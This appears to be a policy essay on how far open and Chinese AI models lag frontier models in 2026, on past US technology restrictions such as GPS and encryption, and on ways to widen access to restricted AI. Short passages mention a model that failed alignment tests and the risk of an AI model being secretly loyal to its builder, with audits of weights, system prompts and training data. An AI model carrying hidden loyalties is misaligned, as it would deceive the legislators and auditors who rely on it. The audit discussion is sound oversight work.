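The strongest evidence against a permanent lead is how quickly followers have been catching up. The Chinese company Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 in July 2026, 37 days after Anthropic released Fable 5 (scaling01, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*). On a test of office work such as spreadsheets and presentations, Kimi K3 scored 1,543 points, just behind Fable 5's 1,574 and ahead of every other model (Artificial Analysis, *Kimi K3*, 2026). Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) noted that American policymakers had taken comfort in estimates that China was six to 12 months behind.

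Kimi K3 came first in a ranking of code for websites but was less impressive elsewhere. The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code* reported that it solved only about 39% of the hardest problems in FrontierMath and was far behind the leaders both there and at exploiting software flaws. In *On Kimi K3*, thezvi estimated that it was at least four months behind overall, with a best guess of six.

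Several groups have measured more systematically how far open-weight models lag. *Open-weight models* collects Epoch AI's estimates since 2025. CAISI compared GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, with earlier American models. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports how GLM-5.2 did on hacking tasks and simulated attacks.

| Estimate | What it measures | Lag behind closed models |
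|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Overall ability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Overall ability since January | 4 months |
| CAISI, 2026 | Overall ability of GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 in 2025 |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Reasoning about furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

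The real lag may be longer than most of these figures, because developers can tune their models to well-known tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones. The estimates also compare open models only with closed models already on sale. If a company's staff get each model three months before its customers, someone using an open model four to seven months behind the public frontier is seven to ten months behind the staff.

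Moonshot has kept releasing models, introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and publishing its weights on 4 November. Reports disagree about how close the model came to closed ones. Schock's *Aufholjagd 🐉 Kimi K3.1 Pro rückt Claude Opus 5.5 auf die Pelle* (2026) put it three points behind Claude Opus 5.5 on Artificial Analysis' index, while EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) put it 11 or 12 points behind the leading closed models.

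### Copying, rivals and chips

Distillation is one reason followers catch up so cheaply. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents found increasingly sophisticated distillation methods, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). US officials accused Moonshot of distilling K3 from Fable 5, according to CTV News' *As AI grows more powerful, a US-China feud threatens safety efforts*. CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* records that China's commerce ministry rejected the accusation and said distillation was common in both countries.

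Fable 5 was on sale for only about 18 days before K3 appeared, so copying it could have improved K3's final training but could hardly account for the whole model. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* that American agencies accused six Chinese companies of training on American models, but that analysts did not think this alone explained the companies' progress.

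Competitors can distill the leader's best model, or train their own models on its outputs, only while the leader sells access to it. Their recent pace of catching up is therefore a poor guide to how fast they could match a superhuman advisor that its developer never released.

Having several rivals also limits a leader, because each can overtake it or sell to the customers it refuses. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three American frontier companies and dozens of strong Chinese ones. But American policy may be slowing the Chinese companies. Since 19 November, a US licensing rule has restricted their use of large amounts of computing power from advanced American chips in overseas data centres.

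The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports, citing unnamed sources, that Zhipu AI had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November, but that American developers' defences against distillation helped delay it and the chip rule could push it into 2027. It also reports that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, writes that Chinese models could lag by up to nine months.

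Longer intervals between releases leave a follower further behind, because the leaders keep improving while its model gets older. Suppose each new Moonshot model matches the best American model of four months earlier. Just before its next release, Moonshot would be ten months behind if it released a model every six months, and 16 months behind if it released one every year. According to scaling01, the length of software tasks that models can complete doubles about every four months. At that rate, the leaders' models could handle tasks 5.7 times as long as Moonshot's could in the first case, and 16 times as long in the second. Other Chinese companies would release models in between, but the same rule affects them.

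### How fast progress would have to be

A leader's advantage in ability grows when progress speeds up by a larger factor than the followers' lag shrinks. The middle of AISI's range for the lag in hacking fell from eight months in 2025 to 5.5 months in 2026, so the gap in ability would have grown if progress had become more than about 1.45 times as fast. METR's central estimate for Anthropic is that progress became 1.9 times as fast, which would mean the gap grew even as the lag shrank. Its estimate for all developers' models was 1.4 times, which would mean the gap stayed about the same. The comparison is crude because METR did not measure hacking alone, but it supports thezvi's remark about K3 that "the months are denser now".

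One such speed-up would not make a lead permanent. With a lag of 5.5 months and METR's central estimate, the leader's models could handle tasks about 2.8 times as long as the followers' could. If progress doubled in speed again and the lag stayed the same, the ratio would be about eight, and after another doubling it would be about 60. To keep the ratio at 2.8, followers would have to cut their lag to less than three months after the first doubling and to about six weeks after the second. A company that releases a major model only every six months could not do that, because its model would be three months old on average even if it matched the leader's on the day it came out.

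A leader could keep pulling away from its followers only if AI sped up AI research several times over and the leader kept its new methods and best models to itself. Research could speed up that much if a company automated most of it, though shortages of chips or power might stop the acceleration first. Once progress slowed, the followers would start to close the gap, unless the leader had already used its advantage to cut off their supply of chips, change the law or take control of the government.

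## Restricted technologies that were later opened to the public

The United States stopped rationing penicillin once factories made enough of it. It has also restricted technologies that were not scarce, because officials feared how an enemy would use them. After restrictions that lasted between eight and about 50 years, it gave the public access to most of what it had withheld in satellite navigation, strong encryption, detailed satellite images and nuclear power, but it has never done so with the design of nuclear weapons.

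### Satellite navigation

The Global Positioning System (GPS) is a group of American military satellites whose signals let a receiver work out its position. Planning documents from 1973 and 1974 already provided for civilian users, according to The Space Review's *The origin of civilian uses of GPS*. Many accounts nonetheless say that only soldiers could use GPS until 1983, when President Reagan opened it to everyone after Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed off course. Reagan responded to the shootdown by promising GPS to civilian aircraft once it was running, according to a statement in the Reagan Library (1983).

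The Pentagon restricted the accuracy of the civilian GPS signal. The designers had expected this open signal to be accurate to about 100 metres and the encrypted military one to about 10, according to the National Research Council's *The Global Positioning System* (1995). In tests the civilian signal was much more accurate than expected, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff recommended limiting it to between 300 and 500 metres. The Pentagon chose 500, then announced in June 1983, two months before the airliner went down, that it would change the limit to 100.

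The method, called selective availability, deliberately added errors. A GPS receiver measures its distance from each satellite by timing a radio signal, which travels about 30 centimetres in a billionth of a second. A clock error of 100 billionths of a second therefore makes a satellite seem 30 metres too near or too far. From 25 March 1990 the Pentagon varied the clocks unpredictably and could also falsify the data on the satellites' orbits. Military receivers had keys that let them remove the errors.

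The Pentagon turned off the deliberate errors in civilian GPS signals in September 1990 for the Gulf War and restored them the following July, according to the official *GPS and Selective Availability Talking Points*. Many American troops carried civilian receivers because military ones were in short supply.

Civilians also found a way around the errors. A station at a precisely known position can compare that position with what GPS reports and broadcast the difference, so that receivers nearby can subtract it. The US Coast Guard and the Federal Aviation Administration were both building such networks, so part of the government was paying to cancel errors that another part was adding. The deliberate errors changed so fast that the stations had to send corrections constantly. Without them, the National Research Council calculated, a satellite's clock would drift by so little that a correction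 for it would stay good to 20 centimetres for about 22 minutes. (The sum is the speed of light, 300 million metres a second, times a drift of 5 parts in 10 trillion, times 1,333 seconds.)

In 1995 the National Research Council recommended immediately turning off the deliberate errors in the civilian GPS signal. Its committee thought the Pentagon should instead jam that signal on the battlefield while American forces used the encrypted one. It also hoped the change might forestall rival navigation systems, since Russia's GLONASS satellites already broadcast a civilian signal without deliberate errors. Citing a study for Congress, the aviation journalist Lopez reported that the errors fed foreign doubts about relying on GPS at all.

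Congress then voted to ban the deliberate GPS errors after 1 May 1996 unless the Pentagon submitted a plan for denying GPS to enemy forces without hindering civilians, according to UNOLS's *Defense Authorization Conference Report*. In March 1996 the White House promised in its *U.S. Global Positioning System Policy* to end the practice within a decade and to review it every year from 2000. Receiver makers welcomed the promise, and their industry council told FlightGlobal that foreign customers could now invest with confidence.

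President Clinton ended Selective Availability, the deliberate errors in civilian GPS signals, at the first review, years earlier than most people expected. Aviation Today's *The Real Reason Selective Availability Was Turned Off* (2000) collected theories about the timing. Some people thought Clinton wanted to undercut Galileo, Europe's planned satellite navigation system, while others thought he wanted to help Vice President Gore's election campaign. The article also suggested that the military had found it no longer needed the errors.

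A declassified memo to Clinton, published by the Clinton Library (2026), gives both military and European reasons for removing the deliberate errors from civilian GPS signals. Defense Secretary William Cohen had concluded that the errors had "minimal military utility" and that American forces could block GPS in a particular region if necessary. Clinton's advisers added that acting then might influence the Europeans, and wrote, "We hope to discourage Galileo's development." Europe built Galileo, its own satellite navigation system, anyway, and it began service in 2016.

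Just after midnight in Washington on 2 May 2000, the deliberate errors in civilian GPS signals disappeared from every satellite within a minute or two. At a station in Kentucky, 95% of position readings fell within 45.0 metres of the true position on 1 May and within 6.3 metres on 3 May, according to *Data From the First Week Without Selective Availability*. This cut the area a user would have to search by a factor of about 51. The station had an unusually good receiver, and the official forecast for ordinary users was an improvement from 100 metres to 20.

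Clinton's order barred the Pentagon from doing anything that would prevent it from restoring the errors. The government gave up that option only in September 2007, when it decided to buy new satellites without the feature, according to the official page *Selective Availability*. The military still has an encrypted signal that is harder to jam or fake.

### Strong encryption

For most of the 20th century, cryptography was used mainly by armies and spies. After the Second World War, American export law put encryption equipment in the same category as weapons, so a company needed a separate licence for each foreign customer. *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* by Diffie and Landau (2005) is the best short history of the restrictions, but it is not neutral. Whitfield Diffie helped invent modern public-key cryptography, and both he and Landau worked for Sun Microsystems,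 a computer company that wanted to export cryptography.

In 1992 the NSA agreed to quick export approval for encryption products whose keys had no more than 40 bits. A personal computer of the time could break a 40-bit message in about a month. Each extra bit doubles the work of trying every possible key, so a 56-bit message would have taken it 65,536 times as long, or roughly 5,500 years. But in July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, broke a 56-bit key in under three days with a specialised machine that cost less than $250,000. Two months later the government allowed freer export of 56-bit products.

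The law restricted exports, but it also weakened encryption in the United States. American computer companies typically made more than half their sales abroad, and selling two versions of a product was expensive and made it clear to foreign customers that theirs was worse. Many companies therefore sold the weak version everywhere.

Officials twice offered stronger encryption in return for a way to read the messages. In 1993 they promoted an 80-bit system for which government agencies would hold spare keys, but few people bought it. Under a two-year plan that began in 1997, they let companies export 56-bit products if the companies promised to build in a way for the authorities to recover keys. They abandoned the plan before the two years were over.

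Software companies had many allies by then. In 1996, an expert panel that Congress had requested, 13 of whose 16 members held security clearances, concluded that wider use of cryptography would do more good than harm. European and Asian competitors were willing to supply what American firms could not. The government itself wanted to buy ordinary commercial software with good encryption, but companies had little reason to make it while they could not export it.

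It had also become hard to stop people from sharing programs. Philip Zimmermann, a programmer with no background in cryptography, wrote a free email encryption program called Pretty Good Privacy, with keys far longer than the rules allowed. A grand jury investigated for over a year and then dropped the case. Meanwhile, MIT Press published the program's source code as a book, in a typeface easy to scan into a computer, and the government did not challenge the publication.

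Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption method called Snuffle and asked the State Department whether he could publish it. The department told him that he needed an arms export licence, even for his academic paper. He sued in February 1995, and the department then dropped its claim about the paper. On 6 May 1999 the Ninth Circuit appeals court ruled by two votes to one, in *Bernstein v. USDOJ*, that the licensing rules for source code violated freedom of speech. The court objected that officials could refuse a licence whenever they thought an export contrary to national security or foreign policy, and that no court could review the refusal.

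Bernstein's victory never became a binding precedent. The government asked for a rehearing, and in September the court withdrew its opinion. The government then changed the rules, and in April 2000 the court sent the case back without deciding it. Bernstein challenged the new rules too, but a judge ruled in 2003 that he lacked standing to sue, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*.

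Congress probably did more than the courts to speed up the loosening of encryption export controls. In 1999 a bill to lift controls on most encryption exports passed all five House committees with jurisdiction over it. On 16 September, before the full House could vote, Vice President Gore announced that the Clinton administration would make similar changes itself. Diffie and Landau note that this let the administration keep control that it would have lost under a new law.

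From 14 January 2000, companies could sell encryption of any strength to private customers in most countries after a single technical review that was supposed to take 30 days. The US Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) kept the licence requirement for many sales to foreign governments and the restrictions on seven countries, including Iran and North Korea. Diffie and Landau call the rules a clever compromise, because the communications that US intelligence agencies most wanted to read were those of governments and national telephone networks.

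### Satellite imagery

American spy satellites began photographing the Soviet Union in 1960. The pictures were secret, and the government kept the existence of the National Reconnaissance Office, which ran the satellites, secret until 1992. The public could buy images from the government's civilian Landsat satellites, but the first of these, launched in 1972, could not show anything much smaller than a football stadium.

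Foreign competition led the United States to loosen its limits on commercial satellite images. Images with 10-metre detail from a French satellite went on sale in 1986, and Russia was selling 2-metre images by 1992. American aerospace companies wanted to enter the market, and in October 1992 the Land Remote Sensing Policy Act gave them a workable way to get licences. In 1994 President Clinton approved the sale of images with detail of about one metre, and Ikonos, the first private satellite that could supply them, went into orbit in 1999. In 2014 the government decided to let one company sell 25-centimetre images. Since 2020 it has put the fewest conditions on satellites that offer nothing better than customers can already buy from companies outside American control.

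In February 1995, President Clinton separately ordered the release of more than 800,000 spy photographs taken between 1960 and 1972. The government's *1994 Annual Report* on official secrecy presented the release as part of a move beyond Cold War habits. The newest photographs were by then 23 years old, so foreign armies gained very little from them, though historians and archaeologists gained a good deal.

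The American government still keeps its best current satellite images secret, and it has also restricted commercial ones. During the invasion of Afghanistan in 2001, it bought exclusive rights to the commercial satellite Ikonos's pictures of the area for about two months. Ukraine relied on commercial images supplied through an American government programme in its war with Russia, and in March 2025 the government temporarily suspended that access.

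### Civilian nuclear power

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 put nuclear technology under a government monopoly. Only the government could own fissile material (the uranium or plutonium that fuels reactors and bombs) or the plants that made it. Information about using the material was secret, whether for weapons or power stations. The Act even cut off Britain and Canada from this information, though their scientists had worked on the wartime bomb.

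The US government's monopoly on nuclear power stations lasted eight years. American manufacturers and electricity companies wanted to build reactors, and secrecy was protecting less as other countries developed the technology. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949, Britain tested one in 1952, and by 1953 Britain was building a nuclear power station. That December President Eisenhower told the United Nations that the nuclear powers should share materials and knowledge for peaceful purposes. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 allowed private firms to own reactors under licence and the government to give nuclear help to countries that promised not to use it for weapons.

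Allowing companies to build nuclear power stations did not by itself lead to many being built. The first full-scale one in the United States, at Shippingport in Pennsylvania, opened in 1957 with a government-owned reactor. Insurers would not cover the largest possible accident, so Congress capped the companies' liability the same year. The government owned all nuclear fuel until 1964.

Opening nuclear technology to other countries also helped India build a nuclear explosive. In 1974 India exploded a device made with plutonium from a Canadian-supplied research reactor that used heavy water from the United States. India had promised to use the reactor for peaceful purposes and said the explosion was peaceful. The United States and other suppliers responded by tightening their export rules, but India kept what it had learned.

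### Nuclear weapon design

For 80 years, the law has treated information about designing nuclear weapons as secret from the moment it exists, even if someone works it out without seeing any government document. Lawyers call such information "born classified". The restriction applies to everyone without a clearance.

Several of the pressures that opened other technologies had little effect on nuclear weapon designs. Five countries had tested nuclear weapons by 1964, and the American government still kept its designs secret. In 1979 a judge stopped a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article about how hydrogen bombs work. The government got the case dismissed after a similar account appeared elsewhere. Diffie and Landau think the government would almost certainly have lost, but because it withdrew, no court has decided whether the secrecy rule is constitutional.

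Historians and anti-nuclear campaigners made more progress in the 1990s, when the Energy Department released records about nuclear tests and radiation experiments on people. According to the History News Network, the Defense Department resisted this effort, and the Clinton administration's attitude had changed by 1999, after a scandal over suspected Chinese espionage. Officials then went back through documents already cleared for release, looking for nuclear secrets that reviewers had missed. The British government was the main recipient of weapon designs, under a 1958 agreement.

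Lists of formerly restricted technologies tend to omit those that the public got only through reinvention, and those that outsiders do not know about. British intelligence researchers invented public-key cryptography by the early 1970s and kept it secret until 1997. The public got it only because Diffie and others invented it again. In the United States, the government can forbid inventors to disclose their patent applications. The NSA did this to a University of Wisconsin professor, according to the National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996). The government later lifted that order, but more than 5,000 others have been in force in recent years. Outsiders cannot tell how many of those inventions would be useful.

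The successes are also not fully independent of one another. American officials opened GPS, encryption and satellite imagery to the public in the 1990s, just after the Cold War ended and while the internet was creating new customers. The three cases may therefore reflect the conditions of that decade more than what usually happens to restricted technologies.

### What caused the openings

| Cause | Where it helped | Its limits |
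|---|---|---|
| Rival suppliers | GPS, encryption, imagery and nuclear power | Other countries' bombs did not open American weapon designs |
| Commercial lobbying | Encryption above all, then GPS, imagery and nuclear power | No industry wanted to sell bomb designs to the public |
| Courts | Bernstein's case put pressure on the encryption rules | No court made a lasting ruling on encryption or bomb designs |
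| Accidents | The 1983 shootdown produced a public promise about GPS | The Pentagon still degraded the signal seven years later |
| Lost secrecy | Free encryption programs; Soviet and British nuclear work | The 1979 hydrogen bomb article changed little |
| Change of doctrine | The Pentagon decided to jam GPS locally instead of degrading it everywhere | The change took five years after experts recommended it |

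Rival suppliers and commercial lobbying did the most to open restricted technologies. A foreign competitor made a restriction less useful and took sales from American firms, which gave them a reason to lobby against the restriction. Even the prospect of a competitor could be enough, since Clinton's advisers cited Galileo, Europe's planned rival to GPS, before it had launched any satellites. Court cases and public scandals mattered less because officials could respond to them without giving up much control.

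In each of the four openings, the government also replaced the old restriction with a narrower one. Regional jamming replaced the deliberate errors in GPS, and licences for exports to foreign governments replaced the limits on encryption keys that had applied to everyone. Satellite companies accepted conditions on their licences, and countries that wanted reactors accepted limits on how they used them. Officials could then protect most of what they cared about without refusing ordinary customers. No narrower restriction was available for bomb designs, because the information a harmless reader might want is largely what a bomb maker needs.

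This suggests that lobbying succeeds partly by making officials look for a substitute for the restriction. Congress asked for a substitute in the GPS bill, which lifted its own ban once the Pentagon had a plan for one. It also explains why the government usually kept the power to bring back part of a restriction after giving it up.

### How well the comparison fits AI

GPS changed little while the Pentagon was degrading the civilian signal, so when it stopped, civilians had nearly the same accuracy as soldiers within minutes. By contrast, when a developer releases an AI model after a year's delay, the public still lacks whatever the developer has built during that year.

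Encryption is a closer match. As computers got faster, a 40-bit key protected messages less well each year, so the same limit on key length became more restrictive. A fixed threshold for dangerous AI abilities could also become more restrictive as ordinary models improve enough to cross it. If officials had updated such a threshold as slowly as they updated key lengths, they might have ended up restricting small businesses' bookkeeping software.

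The length of these restrictions is more worrying. The shortest, on nuclear power, lasted eight years. If AI compressed a century of technological progress into a decade, as MacAskill and Moorhouse think possible, eight years would bring about 80 years' worth of progress. If the government restricted an AI advisor for that long, the public would get access after most of the decisions they needed it for.

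Outsiders could build substitutes for all the technologies that opened. A surveyor could cancel the deliberate GPS errors with one extra station, and Zimmermann wrote his encryption program without a company behind him. Open-weight models are now a similar substitute for people who cannot use the best American ones. But replacing GPS itself was slow and expensive. Galileo, Europe's system, entered service 16 years after Clinton's advisers tried to discourage it. A superhuman AI advisor that its developer never sold might be similarly hard to replace, because rivals would have to build their own without copying it.

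Outsiders also knew what they were missing. The Pentagon published the accuracy of the civilian GPS signal, and every software company knew the permitted encryption key length, so customers could work out their losses and complain to Congress. People cannot lobby as effectively for access to an AI model that a company has not told them about.

None of the older technologies could advise its holder on whether to share it. The Clinton administration relaxed its encryption controls when it saw that it might lose a vote. With a superhuman advisor, it could have foreseen this sooner and perhaps found a smaller concession that would have divided the software companies from the civil liberties groups. Companies without a comparable advisor would have had to guess what the administration was planning.

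An advisor might have shortened some of the restrictions. The National Research Council told the Pentagon in 1995 that degrading the civilian GPS signal was pointless, but the Pentagon did not agree until 2000. An honest advisor that the defence secretary trusted might have settled the question in a week. Such advice would help only where officials were mistaken about their own interests, as they seem to have been with GPS.

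Nearly everyone would want a superhuman advisor, including large companies, so the commercial pressure to open access would be at least as strong as it was for encryption. But officials eased the encryption rules once they could separate ordinary customers from the foreign governments they wanted to spy on. Good strategic advice is much harder to separate into safe and dangerous parts, and officials who feared it might conclude, as they did about bomb design, that there was no limited version they could release.

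## Ways to widen access after it has been restricted

Nobody can recall a model's weights once they are published, but a developer that keeps the weights private can widen access later. When the risks are unclear, this is a reason to restrict access first and lift the restriction if it turns out to be unnecessary. People without access can ask for that, but only the developer, or someone with power over the developer, can do it.

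This asymmetry applies to weights more than to access in general. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw it, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 in June, but can't take back the answers customers already have, some of which rivals may have used for distillation. The asymmetry is therefore a strong reason not to publish a dangerous model's weights, but a much weaker reason not to sell access to the model. Waiting also causes irreversible harm, for example when a tenant gets a better advisor the week after an eviction hearing.

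### How long the restrictions of 2026 lasted

For restrictions still in force, the table counts the days to 5 December.

| Restriction | Start | End | Length | What ended it, or would |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos-class models, for the general public | 7 April | 9 June, with Fable 5 | 63 days | Anthropic finished safeguards it trusted |
| Fable 5, for everyone | 12 June | 1 July | 19 days | Commerce lifted its controls after Anthropic added a classifier and made commitments |
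| Mythos 5, for approved US organisations | 12 June | 26 June | 14 days | A second letter from Commerce |
| GPT-5.6, for all but about 20 companies | 26 June | 9 July | 13 days | Officials agreed after more tests |
| New American models, for British government testers | Reported 24 September | None announced | Unknown | US agencies finishing their own tests |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, for the public | September | Never released | Permanent | A later version replaced it in November |
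| Mythos-class help with hacking and biology, for anyone not vetted | 7 April | Still in force | 242 days | No condition announced |
| Anthropic's newest frontier models, for the public | Announced 30 November | Still in force | Unknown | Better filters against misuse |

The public waited between 13 and 63 days in the three cases that ended with a general release. Each time, the company or the government decided when to end the wait. No restriction expired on a fixed date or was ended by a court or appeal body. Axios described the government and the AI companies as negotiating access case by case. After the controls on Fable 5 ended, Lutnick wrote that officials had worked to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune (2026). That standard is much vaguer than whether a jailbreak fix worked.

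These waits were short partly because the companies had finished products and were losing sales every day. The restrictions still in force cover either help that few customers need, such as writing exploits, or models that the developer itself doubts. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes Amodei saying that Anthropic had also delayed full internal use of one frontier model while it strengthened its monitoring. Most staff therefore had to wait too, which limited the company's head start.

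Fable 5 came back on slightly worse terms. Anthropic added the stricter classifier and included the model in subscriptions only until 7 July, for up to half of a user's weekly allowance.

A restriction can also be lifted too late to undo its effects. Kelly (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that Anthropic and OpenAI released Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September. When news of the American request emerged two days later, anyone in Britain could buy these models, but British testers had lost the chance to examine them before their release.

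### Opening old models while the gap grows

When AI progress speeds up, a fixed release delay can leave the public further behind even if the developer releases every model on time. For example, a law might require each model to go on sale a year after staff start using it. If the staff's best model scores 1 now, 2 after one year, 8 after two and 64 after three, it will score twice as high as the public's best model after one year, four times as high after two and eight times as high after three.

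The public still gains a lot in this example, because its best model is eight times as good after three years as after one. That gain may be all that matters to someone who wants a lease explained, but the ratio between the developer's newest model and the public's best one matters more to someone in a dispute with the developer, or with a government that uses the newest model.

Even a short delay in access can make a large difference on some tasks. Fable 5.2 came out in November, about two months after Fable 5.1. Anthropic reports that the newer model scored 74.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a broad test of expert knowledge, against 65.6% for the earlier one. On a set of paid freelance projects, the newer model scored 41.3% and the earlier one 17.9%. Under a rule that guaranteed everyone the previous version, people limited to that version would have had a model that scored a little lower on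 the exam and less than half as high on the freelance projects.

Kwon and Casper call internal use "upstream" of public release, because a company that uses its best system for research shapes which models the public gets later, and when. Giving outsiders access to last year's model gives them no influence over those choices.

A law could limit the gap in capability between the models available to the public and those available to a developer's staff, instead of limiting the delay before release. For example, it might require the public's best model to score at least half as well as the staff's on agreed tests. The developer could comply by releasing its newest model or by slowing its internal work. But an independent party would have to test the internal models, and existing tests measure coding skill much better than skill at giving political advice.

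### Promises that are hard to break

A country or company that has already won the race to superintelligence loses by keeping a promise to share, so the promise is useful only if somebody else can enforce it. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* gives some grounds for hope. A government can't rewrite a company's terms of service by itself, and powerful people who benefit from a safeguard have a reason to resist its removal. Even removable safeguards could prevent some attempts to seize power, because many leaders might never plan one but take the chance if it arose.

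The table applies two tests to devices that could commit a holder to sharing later.

| Device | Who could remove it | If only the holder has superhuman advice |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry date | Whoever can renew the restriction | Weak, because the holder can argue better at each renewal |
| Published criteria and appeals | The agency that wrote them, or the legislature if they are law | Weak, though the holder must give reasons in public |
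| Maximum delay before release | The company if voluntary, otherwise the legislature | Weak, because the holder can look for ways to restart the clock |
| Equal access for legislatures, courts and auditors | The legislature, if it is in a statute | Strong once it takes effect, because the holder is no longer the only one with the advice |
| Several providers | The agency that buys the advice | Fairly strong if the providers are close in ability |
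| Duty to treat customers equally | The legislature or a regulator | No effect on a model that nobody can buy |

### Expiry dates and maximum delays

The 30-day maximum in Executive Order 14409 is a partial expiry date. The government can have access for at most 30 days before trusted partners do, but the maximum does not limit how long those partners can have access before the public.

A proper expiry date would end the whole restriction unless somebody renewed it. This would change the outcome when nobody acts, and that outcome is what gave the setter so much power in the budget example. A divided legislature would let the restriction lapse instead of leaving it in place, so those who want to keep it would have to win a vote.

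An advisor could weaken this protection by choosing the timing and wording of each vote. Suppose a restriction needs renewal six times, and each vote independently has a 50% chance of passing. The restriction would have a 1.6% chance of surviving all six votes. If an advisor raised the chance of winning each vote to 90%, it would have a 53% chance. Requiring some of the opposition's votes for a second or third renewal would make it harder for an advisor to do this.

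A limit on how long companies can use a model internally before releasing it would cover models they never plan to sell. Such models may become common. In the interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), 20 researchers gave a clear view on what companies would do with models capable of AI research. Half expected companies to keep them internal, and only 20% expected public release. Some thought the need for revenue, leaks, and a culture of boasting would push companies towards openness. Lawmakers would have to decide whether selling a cheaper model distilled from an internal one counts as releasing the original.

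The main objection to a release deadline is that it could force a company to sell a dangerous model. Under such a deadline, OpenAI would have had to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which had failed its alignment tests. A better rule might let the company choose between releasing the model and no longer using it internally. A company that considered a model too dangerous for customers would then also have to stop using it for research. The company could still retrain the model slightly before each deadline and call the result new, unless the deadline applied to a level of ability instead of a version number.

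### Criteria and appeals

Published criteria help excluded organisations only if the criteria stay the same long enough for them to qualify. Between April and the end of June 2026, the deciding factor changed from the importance of an organisation's software to nationality, and then to a place on an approved list, so a foreign hospital that had spent the spring improving its security to qualify would not have been helped by that work.

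Criteria for lifting a restriction matter as much as criteria for joining a list. After the June dispute, Anthropic and several large technology companies began drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The scale would measure how much more a jailbreak lets a user do than existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much skill it requires, and how easily others could find it. Amazon's method would presumably have scored low on the first criterion, because weaker public models could find the same flaws. If officials had agreed in advance to restrict a model only above a certain score, they would have had to lift the restriction once a fix brought the score below it.

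The companies drafting the scale sell or host AI models, so they have an interest in mild scores. Governments also don't have to follow the scale. A neutral body could adopt the same four questions, and a court could then ask whether officials had answered them reasonably.

Appeals would also have to be fast. The June controls ended before a court could rule on them. A panel could have five days to decide an appeal, and access would reopen if it missed the deadline. Officials could still ask the panel to extend a restriction on a model that attackers were actively using.

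### Sharing the advisor with those who check its holder

Forethought proposes different access rules for different AI abilities. Help developing weapons should stay restricted, under the supervision of several government bodies. Hacking ability should go first to people securing critical systems and then more widely. Many employees and outside auditors should share the ability to do AI research, so that no small team can secretly alter the next model. Developers should normally make strategic advice available to the public, because it is mostly beneficial and one person with exclusive use of it could gain an overwhelming advantage.

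If a company or government considers an AI's strategic advice too dangerous for the public, Forethought proposes giving a trusted group the same access as the head of state and the company's executives. The group would include the company's board, regulators, legislators from several parties, officials from trusted foreign governments, journalists and academics. If that were impossible, several trusted parties should at least see logs of how the people with access used the AI. The logs would reveal a plan to postpone an election, for example, but the opposition would still lack the AI's help in devising a response.

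Equal access has an advantage over the other measures because the people enforcing the rule would have advice as good as the holder's. A legislature could ask the AI advisor how the government might try to get around the guarantee of equal access, and amend the law in time. This works only if the guarantee takes effect on the day the holder starts using the advisor. If a law gave courts access "after a national security review", only the government could use the advisor until the review ended.

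The guarantee must also cover computing power. Forethought warns that sharing a model may achieve little if a few people control the computing power needed to get the best results from it. At Fable 5.2's prices, running 1,000 copies costs about $173,000 a day, or about $17 million for 100 days a year. Most national legislatures could afford that, although a superhuman advisor might cost far more to run.

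Legislators would also need to know that they had the same model as the president. Forethought suggests recording a digital fingerprint of a model's weights after training, to show whether anyone has altered them. An auditor could compare the fingerprints of the two copies. But identical weights could still run with different system prompts, so the auditor would have to check those too. The model might also be secretly loyal to whoever built it, and every copy would then have the same bias. Auditors would need access to its training data and code to look for secret loyalties.

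Auditors already have some of this access. According to CyberScoop, METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture have "employee-like access" to Anthropic's models. Anthropic granted it voluntarily so that they could examine the models, not to get advice for other institutions. A statute would make it harder to withdraw, and a separate statute could give courts and legislatures a right to use the models for their own work.

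### Several providers and equal service

A government that gets its advice from several companies can ask them all the same question and investigate when the answers differ. It also keeps working if one supplier withdraws. Forethought especially recommends using several suppliers for military systems, since a single supplier could give them all the same hidden loyalty. If a country merged its AI projects into one, Forethought would still favour letting several organisations sell access to the resulting model. Customers could then choose between sellers, but every seller's model would have the same faults.

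A Brookings article suggests requiring AI companies to serve customers without discrimination, as American law required of railroads and later of telegraph and telephone companies. The article is mainly about competition. It notes that the coding tool Cursor lets users choose among models from different developers, and that Cursor and the AI company xAI would have reasons to favour each other once they had the same owner.

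A duty of equal service would help a small security firm that a developer had left off its partner list. Developers could still refuse customers who posed a real danger, so there would be disputes about which customers did. A company that kept its best model for internal use would still comply with the duty, unless the law counted the company's own research staff as customers.

### Sharing with other countries

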